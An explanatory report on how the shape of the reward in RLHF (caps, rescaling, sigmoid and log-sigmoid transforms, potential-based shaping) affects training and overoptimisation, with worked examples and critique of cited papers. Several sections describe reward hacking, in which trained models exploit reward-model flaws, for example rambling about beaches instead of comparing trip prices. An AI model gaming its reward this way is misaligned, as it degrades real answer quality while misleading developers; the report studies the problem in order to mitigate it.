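# How the shape of the reward affects alignment in reinforcement learning from human feedback

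## What is the reward in RLHF, and what is meant by its shape?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The reward is the single number that the reward model gives to an answer. The language model then learns to write answers with high rewards. Researchers first tried the method on simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) was among the first papers to apply it to language models, and it became famous with ChatGPT.

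Developers often change the score before they train on it. They may cap it, compress it so that high scores count for less, rescale it, subtract a penalty for long answers, or add it to the scores of other reward models. The raw score is usually called the proxy reward because it stands in, imperfectly, for the quality that people want. The reward's shape is the curve that maps the proxy reward to the number used in training, plus any penalties.

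RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the training after pretraining into three kinds: imitation of good answers, training on preferences (which includes RLHF), and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics. Most problems with reward shape arise because a reward model's scores have no such check.

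### From comparisons to a score

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the recipe that later work builds on. They first collected demonstrations of good answers to about 13,000 prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate them, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model is the reference model, against which researchers measure how far reinforcement learning has moved the model.

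Next, to train the reward model, contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model was a language model with six billion parameters, with its last layer replaced so that it output one number instead of text.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote answers to 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

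One reason to collect comparisons instead of absolute scores is that people struggle to score answers consistently. Ziegler and colleagues found this in early experiments, and also found that comparisons were almost as useful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, adds that people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. These choices are still noisy. In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training data about 70% of the time. Where people disagree, no model could do much better.

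To turn choices into scores, the standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and large differences give values close to 0% or 100%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

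Suppose two answers to the same prompt, A and B, score 3 and 1. The difference is 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the model predicts that 88% of people would choose A. Adding 100 to both scores changes neither the difference nor the prediction, so people's choices cannot be used to distinguish the two scorings. An answer to a different prompt that scores 7 is not necessarily better than A, because nobody compared the two. The size of the difference between answers to the same prompt does matter. Doubling both scores, to 6 and 2, raises the prediction to 98%.

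*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) states that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward leaves the Bradley-Terry model unchanged. It also notes that the added amount can matter once a curved function is applied to the reward. For example, a cap at 5 leaves scores of 3 and 1 unchanged but turns 103 and 101 into 5 and 5. This removes the preference for A, although both pairs of scores represented the same preference before the cap.

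Subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same prompt removes this offset, and the difference is called the centred reward. If the reference answer scores 2 in the first scoring, it scores 102 in the second, so A's centred reward is 1 in both. Earlier, Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores by one constant so that the human demonstrations averaged 0, and Ziegler and colleagues set the mean to 0 and the variance to 1 over answers from the original model. Neither method removes an offset that differs from prompt to prompt, because each shifts the scores for all prompts by the same constant.

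### What training maximises

The reinforcement learning stage does not simply chase the score. Its standard objective is to find the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The prompt is x, π's answer to it is y, and the reward is r(x, y). E stands for the average over prompts and answers, so the first term is the model's average reward. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, π_ref, as measured by KL divergence. This is the average, over the answers that π writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under π and its probability under π_ref. It is zero when the two models behave identically and positive otherwise. The KL coefficient, β, sets the weight of this penalty, so a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started.

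Suppose an answer scores 3, and training has made it twenty times as likely as it was under the reference model. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is about 0.3, which leaves a reward of 2.7. With β at 1, the penalty is about 3, which cancels almost all of the reward.

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the model's answers varied and within the range of text where the reward model's scores can be trusted. In their story-continuation tasks, the penalty also helped define the goal, since they asked people to judge style alone and relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic. The objective has an exact solution, so one can derive how a change in r would affect an ideally trained model.

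Real training only approximates that solution, and the reward's effect depends on the algorithm. The two main algorithms both convert the reward into an advantage, which measures how much better an answer did than expected, but they estimate the expected reward differently.

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a second network, the critic, to predict at each token of an answer how much reward is still to come. PPO makes tokens that lead to more reward than the critic predicted more likely, and the rest less likely. It also limits how much any one update can change these probabilities.

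*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) to save the computing resources a critic uses. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the advantage for every token in that answer. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

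A third algorithm, A2C (Advantage Actor-Critic), has a critic like PPO's but no limit on the size of an update.

A critic has to learn the actual size of the rewards, so it must learn different values for a group of answers with rewards 1, 2 and 3 than for one with rewards 10, 20 and 30, but GRPO gives the two groups identical advantages. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that if every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns from that prompt only through the KL penalty. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted this penalty from the reward token by token, while the GRPO objective in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) keeps it as a separate term, so it does not enter the comparison within the group.

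### Reward hacking

In reward hacking, a model raises its proxy reward by exploiting the reward model's errors while the real quality of its answers stalls or falls. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with PPO on the reward model's unaltered score. One test prompt asked for help comparing the price of a trip to the Caribbean with the price of a trip to Las Vegas. The trained model cheerfully agreed, then wrote at length about beautiful beaches, clear water, snorkelling, spas and horseback riding without comparing prices.

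That answer isn't rude, garbled or off the general subject, and a reward model that had learned to favor long, warm, detailed answers might score it well. In a stranger example from Fu and colleagues, a model asked for slides on chip design in aerospace produced a meaningless string of technical and celestial words. Fu and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate patterns they saw repeatedly, so they don't show how common each pattern is. The usual way to detect the problem is to track the proxy reward alongside the win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the trained model's answer to a baseline's. If the proxy reward keeps rising while the win rate falls, the model is probably hacking the reward.

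A related failure lies outside the definition. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers that mostly copied whole sentences from the article, and their labellers preferred these summaries even to ones written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the reward model had predicted the labellers' choices correctly, and the labels themselves were at fault. Changing the shape of the reward can limit how much training relies on doubtful scores, but it cannot add a preference that the labellers never expressed.

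### Four operations under one name

People use "reward shaping" for several operations that have little in common mathematically. Retraining the reward model, or averaging the weights of several reward models, is another kind of remedy because it changes the scores themselves rather than how training uses them.

Combining scores is the most drastic of the four operations. A developer may have one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, but training requires a single number. The simplest option is to add the two scores. An answer that scores 4 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness then ties with one that scores 1 for each, which the developer may not have intended. Wang and colleagues treat how to combine rewards and how to transform a single reward as separate questions, though they offer one formula for both.

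Subtracting a penalty can also change which answer scores highest. Suppose one answer scores 4 with 600 words and another scores 3.5 with 200 words. A penalty of 0.002 per word lowers the scores to 2.8 and 3.1, so the shorter answer now scores higher. The KL penalty is also a subtracted penalty. Fu and colleagues' PPO code includes both a KL penalty and a length penalty, even in runs whose reward they otherwise leave unchanged, so "unshaped" in their comparisons means that they have not altered the score itself.

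Rescaling applies a linear function to the scores, so at any given moment a gain of one point is worth as much at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Fu and colleagues test two versions. Meanstd subtracts the running mean of the rewards and divides by their running standard deviation, while Minmax uses the running minimum and maximum to map the scores to the range from 0 to 1. Rescaling changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. For example, halving every reward while the penalty's coefficient β stays at 0.1 has the same optimum as keeping the raw rewards and doubling β to 0.2. Because the running statistics change during training, the effective strength of the penalty changes too.

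Transforming passes the score through a curve, so that a one-point increase in score changes the reward more in some parts of the range than in others. The simplest example is a cap. Fu and colleagues also test a method that borrows its limits from rescaling and caps scores at one standard deviation above and below the running mean. Two smoother curves appear again later in this report. PAR (Preference as Reward), which Fu and colleagues propose, takes the sigmoid of the centred reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the answer to the reference answer. LSC (the log-sigmoid-centred transformation), from Wang and colleagues, takes the logarithm of that probability. The values below are calculated from the two formulas.

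| Centred reward | PAR | LSC |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | −3.05 |
| −1 | 0.27 | −1.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | −0.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 0.99 | −0.01 |

The two curves are nearly the same at high scores. Going from 3 to 5 increases the reward by about 0.04 under either curve, compared with 2 if the raw score were the reward. This flattening is called saturation. The curves differ at low scores, where going from −3 to −1 increases the reward by 0.22 under PAR and by 1.74 under LSC, which is close to the raw score's increase of 2.

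The choice of reference also matters, because it determines where on the curve an answer falls. PAR uses ordinary answers from the reference model. For helpfulness, LSC uses the score that only the best 15% of the reference model's answers exceed, so the same answer usually falls further to the left under LSC. Both curves always rise, so with a fixed reference neither changes which of two answers to a prompt scores higher.

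## Why does reshaping matter if the ranking of answers stays the same?

Reshaping matters because the training objective weighs each answer's reward against a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The result therefore depends on how far apart the rewards are, as well as which answer scores higher. Applying a curve that always rises keeps the ranking but changes the gaps between rewards. This would make no difference if developers used the reward only to pick the better of two answers.

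### The ideally trained model

For a single prompt, the objective is to find the probabilities π(y) that maximise

Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

The solution is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

We calculate it by multiplying each answer's probability under the reference model by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, then dividing by Z, the sum of these products over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Researchers call this exponential tilting. The result is older than RLHF for language models, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses it to train a model without a separate reward model.

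The proof is short. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z. If we put this in place of r(y) in the objective, the terms in π_ref cancel and leave

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only maximum.

For any two answers A and B, Z cancels and the formula becomes

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

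A ranking determines only which of two answers, A or B, has the higher reward. The size of the gap, r(A) − r(B), determines how far training shifts the odds of producing A rather than B. With β at 1, a gap of 1 multiplies those odds by about 2.7, and a gap of 5 multiplies them by about 148.

Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the gaps between rewards, so the optimum stays the same even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. Multiplying every reward by a constant changes the optimum in the same way as dividing the KL coefficient β by that constant, because only the ratio r/β appears in the formula. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, use this to simplify their proofs by dividing the objective by β and treating the rescaled reward as the reward from then on.

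Unlike a linear one, a nonlinear curve shrinks or stretches some reward gaps more than others. If a prompt had only two possible answers, changing β could always reproduce the curve's effect on that prompt, but with three or more answers it usually can't.

In an example from Wang and colleagues, people prefer one answer to the reference answer 99% of the time and another answer 99.9% of the time. With β at 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second answer against the first by about 10. Under LSC, the factor is 1.01. Few people would notice the difference between the two answers, and a learned reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

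### Four answers to one prompt

Suppose a prompt has only four possible answers. The reference model gives a poor answer 50% of the time, an ordinary one 30% and a good one 19%, with centred rewards of −2, 0 and 2. The remaining 1% of the time, it gives a bad answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model and scores 8. The table below applies the tilting formula to this example, and its last column shows the KL divergence from the reference model.

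| Reward used in training | β | Poor (−2) | Ordinary (0) | Good (2) | Flawed (8) | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | – | 50% | 30% | 19% | 1% | 0 |
| Raw | 1 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 4.4% | 94.4% | 4.18 |
| Capped at 2 | 1 | 3.7% | 16.3% | 76.1% | 4.0% | 0.92 |
| LSC (log-sigmoid) | 1 | 15.4% | 38.8% | 43.2% | 2.6% | 0.30 |
| PAR (sigmoid) | 1 | 36.5% | 32.0% | 29.7% | 1.8% | 0.05 |
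| PAR (sigmoid) | 0.2 | 4.2% | 16.9% | 72.0% | 6.9% | 0.89 |
| Raw | 2.2 | 14.9% | 22.2% | 34.9% | 28.1% | 0.90 |

All of these rewards rank the four answers in the same order, except that the cap ties the top two. Under the raw reward, the flawed answer's weight is 0.01 × exp(8), or about 30, while the good answer's is 0.19 × exp(2), or about 1.4. The flawed answer therefore outweighs the good one, even though the reference model almost never wrote the flawed one.

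The cap gives the good answer and the flawed one the same reward, so their odds stay at the reference model's 19 to 1 at any β. This works so well here because the cap equals the good answer's score. With a cap of 5, the flawed answer would have a 46% probability.

With β at 1, the exponential in the tilting formula undoes the logarithm in LSC. An answer's weight is then its reference probability times the estimated chance that a person would prefer it to the reference answer. Raising that chance from even to nearly certain can at most double the weight, so a score of 8 gains very little over a score of 2.

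PAR's rewards all lie between 0 and 1, so with β at 1, training can't multiply the odds between any two answers by more than about 2.7. The flawed answer's share is the lowest of any trained model in the table, but mainly because training has hardly changed the model. The poor answer is still the most common. Lowering β to 0.2 raises the limit to about 148. The good answer's share then rises to 72%, and the flawed answer's to 7%.

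It is therefore fairer to compare curves at the same distance from the reference model than at the same β. Under the raw reward, the model drifts as far at a β of about 2.2 as it does under PAR at 0.2, and the probability is then 35% for the good answer and 28% for the flawed one. No value of β raises the good answer above about 35% under the raw reward. If β is small, the model mostly gives the flawed answer, and if β is large, it stays close to where it started. In this example, a stronger KL penalty cannot match the effect of PAR's curve.

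The example assumes that the score of 8 is a mistake. If that answer were excellent, the raw reward would produce the best model in the table, and applying a curve would make the model worse. The formula is the same in both cases, so the choice of a curve depends on how much one trusts high scores.

### Choosing the best of N samples

Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without training the language model. The reference model writes N answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Reshaping the scores with any strictly increasing function doesn't change which answer is kept.

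In the example, the flawed answer wins whenever it appears among the samples. That happens 15% of the time with 16 samples and 47% of the time with 64, whether the developer uses the raw reward, LSC or PAR. A cap can change the result because it creates ties that the developer must break in some other way. Otherwise, the developer has to draw fewer samples or improve the reward model.

### The optimum and the route to it

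The tilting formula describes the policy that perfect training would reach. Real training takes many small steps from the reference model and may stop well short of that policy. Training can also proceed quite differently under two rewards that have the same optimum.

The simplest reshaping adds a constant to every reward. Suppose a model chooses between answers A and B with equal probability, and one parameter sets the log-odds of A. The rewards are 3 and 1, and we ignore the KL penalty. A basic policy-gradient method samples an answer and multiplies its reward by the rate at which the parameter changes that answer's log-probability. The result is 1.5 for A and −0.5 for B, an average of 0.5. If we add 100 to both rewards, the results become 51.5 and −50.5. The average is still 0.5, but a single sample now gives almost no information about that average.

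Subtracting a baseline of 102 from the enlarged rewards fixes this, because every sample then gives exactly 0.5. PPO's critic and GRPO's group mean both act as baselines, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives variance reduction as the reason for using a critic. Centring a reward can therefore help training even when it doesn't change the optimum.

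The scale of the reward also affects training. Multiplying both the reward and β by 10 doesn't change the optimal policy, but it makes every gradient ten times as large. In plain gradient ascent, this is the same as raising the learning rate tenfold.

Under GRPO, scaling the rewards is no longer equivalent to changing β. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group, so doubling every reward has no effect, but halving β still weakens the KL penalty if that penalty is a separate term. This division would also widen the narrow range of PAR's rewards. In the four-answer example, the PAR rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.3 under the reference model, so a GRPO run with β at 1 would start out roughly as if β were 0.3.

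A nonlinear curve changes how training proceeds as well as the policy it ends with. Under the raw reward, the reference model's average in the example is −0.54, so the flawed answer starts with an advantage of 8.54 and the good one with 2.54. Each sample of the flawed answer therefore gets 3.4 times as strong a push as each sample of the good one. Under PAR the ratio is only 1.2. But a group of eight samples contains the flawed answer only about 8% of the time at first, so a run on the raw reward could seem to go well for a while before the flawed answer became dominant.

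### Shaping that leaves the optimum alone

Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, reward shaping often means adding rewards to guide a learner towards a goal without changing the goal, which is hard to do. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

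The standard solution comes from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). Klassen's slides of the same name (2016) on that paper illustrate it with a simpler bicycle example. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step in the right direction. One step forward and one step back now earn 1 in total, so riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step back, the extra rewards cancel and the loop earns −2 in total.

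Ng and colleagues generalised this idea. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and for each move from s to s′ add the reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. According to Yang and colleagues, nearly all language-model training uses γ = 1. Ng and colleagues proved that adding rewards of this form never changes which behaviour is optimal. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other change to the reward can change the optimum, except multiplying it by a positive constant.

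To apply this to a language model, treat the prompt and the tokens written so far as the state, and the next token as the move. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) sets the problem up this way. The reward arrives only with the token that ends the answer, and every finished answer then leads to a single end state with no further reward. With γ at 1, the extra rewards over an answer of T tokens add up to

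[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(end) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(end) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last potentials remain in the sum. Suppose the prompt has potential 2 and the end state has potential 0. An answer that passes through potentials of 5 and 4 collects +3, −1 and −4, a total of −2. One that passes through 1 and 7 collects −1, +6 and −7, which is also −2. Every answer to the prompt loses the same amount, so the loss cancels in the tilting formula. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses the same equivalence for token-by-token rewards with a KL penalty.

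The end state's potential has to be zero. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives this as the only requirement on the potential when episodes are finite. If finished answers could have different potentials, the differences would not cancel and would act as a new reward.

A potential can change how the model learns. The reward model scores only complete answers, while a potential gives feedback at every token. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms that learn action values, adding such rewards produces the same updates as starting from different initial values. A good potential therefore works like a good first guess. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad one can slow learning without limit, because the policy-invariance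 theorem guarantees the same optimum but does not limit the time needed to reach it.

Most of what language-model researchers call reward shaping has no such guarantee. Yang and colleagues describe shaping as a way to guide training without substantially altering the optimal policy, but their examples include rewards for length, format and style. These add different amounts to different answers, so they do alter the optimal policy. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies rewards generated by a language model, is more careful and claims no invariance for them. It warns that a bonus added at every step can favour longer episodes. In a language model each step is a token, so such a bonus would reward long answers.

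Potential-based shaping also can't fix reward hacking. In the four-answer example, it would leave the flawed answer at 94%, because it is designed to preserve the optimum of the original reward. PAR, LSC and caps help against a flawed reward because they change that optimum.

### An attempt to learn the potential

In *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chu (2026) tries to get the benefits of shaping while keeping the guarantee. The method, MeRLa, trains a small network on 64 auxiliary tasks before reinforcement learning begins. The network takes numerical representations of the prompt and complete answer from a frozen copy of the reference model and outputs a single number, which Chu multiplies by 0.3 and adds to the reward model's score. One part of the network's training objective favours total rewards that separate preferred answers from rejected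 ones. Another, the conservation loss, penalises the network for departing from a sum of potential differences.

Chu reports large gains from MeRLa on LLaMA-3-8B. Adding it to GRPO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following test judged by GPT-4-Turbo, from 84.3% to 90.8%, and accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 44.5% to 53.4%. Adding it to PPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 78.6% to 85.2%. Chu averaged the results over three runs but tested only one base model.

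The claim that MeRLa preserves the optimum has much weaker support than these results. Chu's sum of potential differences stops at the complete answer, and nothing in the formula sets the potential of a complete answer to zero. With γ at 1, the sum equals the potential of the complete answer minus the potential of the prompt. Chu's proof sketch treats this quantity as independent of the policy, but it depends on the answer, which the policy chooses. Any scoring of answers fits this form if the scores are the potentials of complete answers and every partial answer has a potential of zero. Chu's reported conservation loss of 0.0034 is therefore not evidence that the optimum stayed the same.

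Setting the potential of finished answers to zero would restore the guarantee but make the method useless in this form. The network's number would be the same for every answer to a prompt, so it could not help separate preferred answers from rejected ones, and GRPO would remove it when subtracting the group's mean.

The most likely explanation for the gains is that the network acts as a second reward model, trained on further comparisons, and improves the results by changing the optimum. Chu acknowledges that the invariance is exact only when the conservation loss is zero and writes that the remaining bias "appears beneficial in practice". Chu also argues that MeRLa cannot reduce expected performance because it preserves the optimal policy. That argument would fail even if the network were a true potential, because a bad potential can slow learning, so a training run of fixed length can end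 with a worse model.

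## Why flatten the reward at high scores?

The argument for flattening is that reward models are least reliable about the answers they score highest, and that training gives those answers the most weight because the tilting formula is exponential in the reward. If both claims are true, making further gains count for less at high scores should limit the damage from the reward model's errors.

### Evidence that high scores mislead

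Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the standard experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements cost too much to collect throughout a training run, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model, a six-billion-parameter model from Ouyang and colleagues, and treated its score as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, always in favour of the answer with the higher gold score, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model's answers for the proxy score, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score.

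The gold score rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fit the change in gold score, R:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

PPO: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b, where the gain is a²/4b, and returns to zero at d = a/b. Halving b therefore doubles both the peak gain and the value of d where it occurs. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on samples of up to 60,000. Under PPO, a was nearly the same for every size of reward model, but larger reward models had a lower b, which delayed the decline. Adding a KL penalty had an effect similar to stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

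The decline in the gold score matters more for reward shape than the gap between the gold and proxy scores. Suppose a reward model's errors were independent random noise, with both the noise and true quality normally distributed and equally variable. Each extra point of proxy score would then bring half a point of true quality on average, at any score. A developer could correct for that by halving the reward, and flattening it would only discard information. But under that kind of noise the gold score could never fall as the proxy score rose, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have some other distribution or that there is another kind of error.

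Best-of-n sampling gives clearer evidence, because every answer comes from the unchanged reference model and increasing n only selects for higher proxy scores. When the gold score falls as n increases, then near the top of the proxy range, answers with higher proxy scores must be worse on average.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with current models and asked how much the amount of preference data matters. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion, and their largest dataset has 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

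√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds about log M, further drift brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation. More data raises this ceiling slowly. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 10.3 to 12.6, and its square root by only 11%. The formula fits their measurements closely, with an R² of 97% to 99%. It suggests that the right place to flatten a reward depends on how much data the reward model had, so a cap that suits one reward model may be too high or too low for another.

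These experiments measure quality against another reward model. Fu and colleagues instead used DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, as an outside judge. Their reward model estimated the chance that a trained model's answer beats the reference answer, and they compared this estimate with the win rate according to DeepSeek-V3. The two agreed fairly well until the estimate reached about 0.8. Above that, a higher estimate was a much weaker sign of a higher win rate.

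A preference estimate of 0.8 corresponds to a centred reward of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, which is not extreme. The exact threshold probably won't carry over to other reward models, since this one had only two billion parameters and predicted about 70% of test comparisons correctly.

### Why errors at the top cost more

The damage from an error depends on where it occurs, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show. They replace each answer's true quality with its percentile among the reference model's answers, from 0 to 1, and suppose that the proxy uses the same percentiles but assigns some of them to the wrong answers. If q(u) is the true percentile of the answer that the proxy places at u, the ideally trained model's chance of beating a random reference answer is

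∫ q(u) · exp(u/β) du / ∫ exp(u/β) du, with both integrals from 0 to 1

The KL divergence depends only on β, so it stays fixed in this comparison. The factor exp(u/β) weights errors at high scores far more heavily than errors at low scores.

With β at 0.1, a perfect proxy gives a win rate of 90.0%. Reversing the order of the worst half of the answers lowers it only to 89.8%, but reversing the best half lowers it to 59.5%. With the best half reversed, the win rate peaks at about 63% as β decreases, then falls towards 50%, because the model increasingly gives the answer that the proxy ranks first, which is really the median answer. Misranking only the best answers can therefore produce the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured.

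Zhang and colleagues draw a different lesson from this than the advocates of flattening do. In their calculations, a proxy that ranks only the best 10% of answers correctly and misgrades the rest gets close to the optimal win rate at moderate KL divergence. They therefore try to make the reward model better at the top. Their rewards come from rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria that a language model writes for each prompt and another checks. At first, these rubrics picked the better of two answers from a strong model only 40.3% of the time, compared with 66.2% for answers from a weaker one. (Ties counted as errors, so 40.3% isn't necessarily worse than guessing.)

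GPT-4.1 improved the rubrics by comparing strong answers and adding criteria that separated them. In one medical case, it added a requirement to mention urgent imaging. Accuracy on the strong model's answers rose to between 48% and 49% with rubrics refined using four such comparisons. In long training runs on health and finance prompts, models trained on the original rubrics peaked early and declined quickly, while those trained on the most refined rubrics held their gains for much longer.

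A saturating curve would suppress the distinctions that Zhang and colleagues worked to add. Flattening makes sense when a developer can't improve the reward model at high scores, or can't tell whether an improvement has worked. This will often be the case, since even Zhang and colleagues' best rubrics were right on fewer than half of the difficult pairs.

### Four saturating curves

If c is the centred reward, a hard cap replaces it with min(c, m), where m is the cap. The other three curves are smooth. PAR is σ(c), LSC is log σ(c), and the third is tanh(c), which runs from −1 to 1.

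The table gives the slope of each curve, which is roughly how much the reward rises per point of score for a small increase in score. The raw reward has a slope of 1 everywhere.

| Centred reward | Cap at 3 | tanh | PAR | LSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

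The pattern within each column matters more than the size of the numbers, since changing β can offset any constant factor. A cap leaves the reward unchanged up to a limit, then removes all incentive to score higher. It suits a developer who knows where the scores stop being reliable. The smooth curves reduce the incentive gradually, which is safer when that point is uncertain.

The same theory covers the tanh curve and PAR, because tanh(c) = 2σ(2c) − 1. Training on tanh with a KL coefficient of β has the same optimum as doubling the centred rewards, applying PAR and using a coefficient of β/2. The doubling makes the steep region of the curve narrower than PAR's.

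### Deriving LSC

Wang and colleagues derive their curve from a goal instead of choosing it for its shape. Call an answer good if a person would prefer it to a reference answer to the same prompt. Now imagine the simplest way to produce good answers. The reference model writes an answer, a person compares it with the reference answer, and if it loses, the model tries again. By Bayes' rule, the answers that survive have the distribution

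π_target(y) = π_ref(y) · P(good | y) / Z

where Z is the overall chance that an answer is good. The tilting formula shows that training on a reward u produces probabilities proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(u(y)/β). With β at 1, the two distributions match if exp(u) equals P(good | y), so the reward has to be the logarithm of that probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference answer's score. This gives

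u = log σ(r − r_ref)

Other values of β raise the probability to the power 1/β. With β at 0.5, the target is proportional to the square of P(good | y), as if each answer had to win two independent comparisons to be kept, and with β at 0.1 it would have to win ten.

The derivation explains why LSC hardly separates the two answers in the earlier example. They beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time, so both almost always pass the imaginary test. With β at 1, LSC multiplies the odds of the second answer against the first by the ratio of those probabilities, about 1.01. If each answer had to win ten comparisons, the factor would still be only about 1.1.

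The derivation of LSC assumes that the goal is to beat the reference answer. Someone who wants the best possible answer has no reason to accept that LSC gives little extra reward for raising the probability of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9%. The derivation also assumes that the reward model's probabilities are correct, although high ones can be wrong.

### Choosing the reference

The reference determines where LSC flattens. Below the reference, the curve is close to a straight line, and above it, the reward soon stops rising. If the reference is too low, ordinary answers already count as good, so training has little left to improve. If it is too high, nearly every answer falls on the straight part, so LSC behaves like the raw reward.

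Wang and colleagues recommend a reference that represents a good answer, that the model can achieve, and that falls in the range where the reward model's predictions are still meaningful. For helpfulness, they used the 85th percentile of the reference model's scores by default, which worked in their experiments but isn't the only value consistent with the derivation. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that", since a refusal is already harmless enough.

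Suppose the scores on a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The average answer then scores about 2.1 points below the 85th-percentile reference, and LSC's slope at that score is 0.89. The slope would be 0.5 if the average score were the reference. The higher reference keeps the incentive to improve strong until the model regularly writes answers that were once among its best. But the curve also stays steep at higher scores, possibly including scores that are inaccurate.

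To estimate the percentile, Wang and colleagues sample 64 answers per prompt, score them, and train two small models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the scores. They then calculate the percentile from these predictions, assuming that the scores are normally distributed.

PAR doesn't need such an estimate. Fu and colleagues averaged the sigmoid over ten reference answers by default but found that just one worked about as well.

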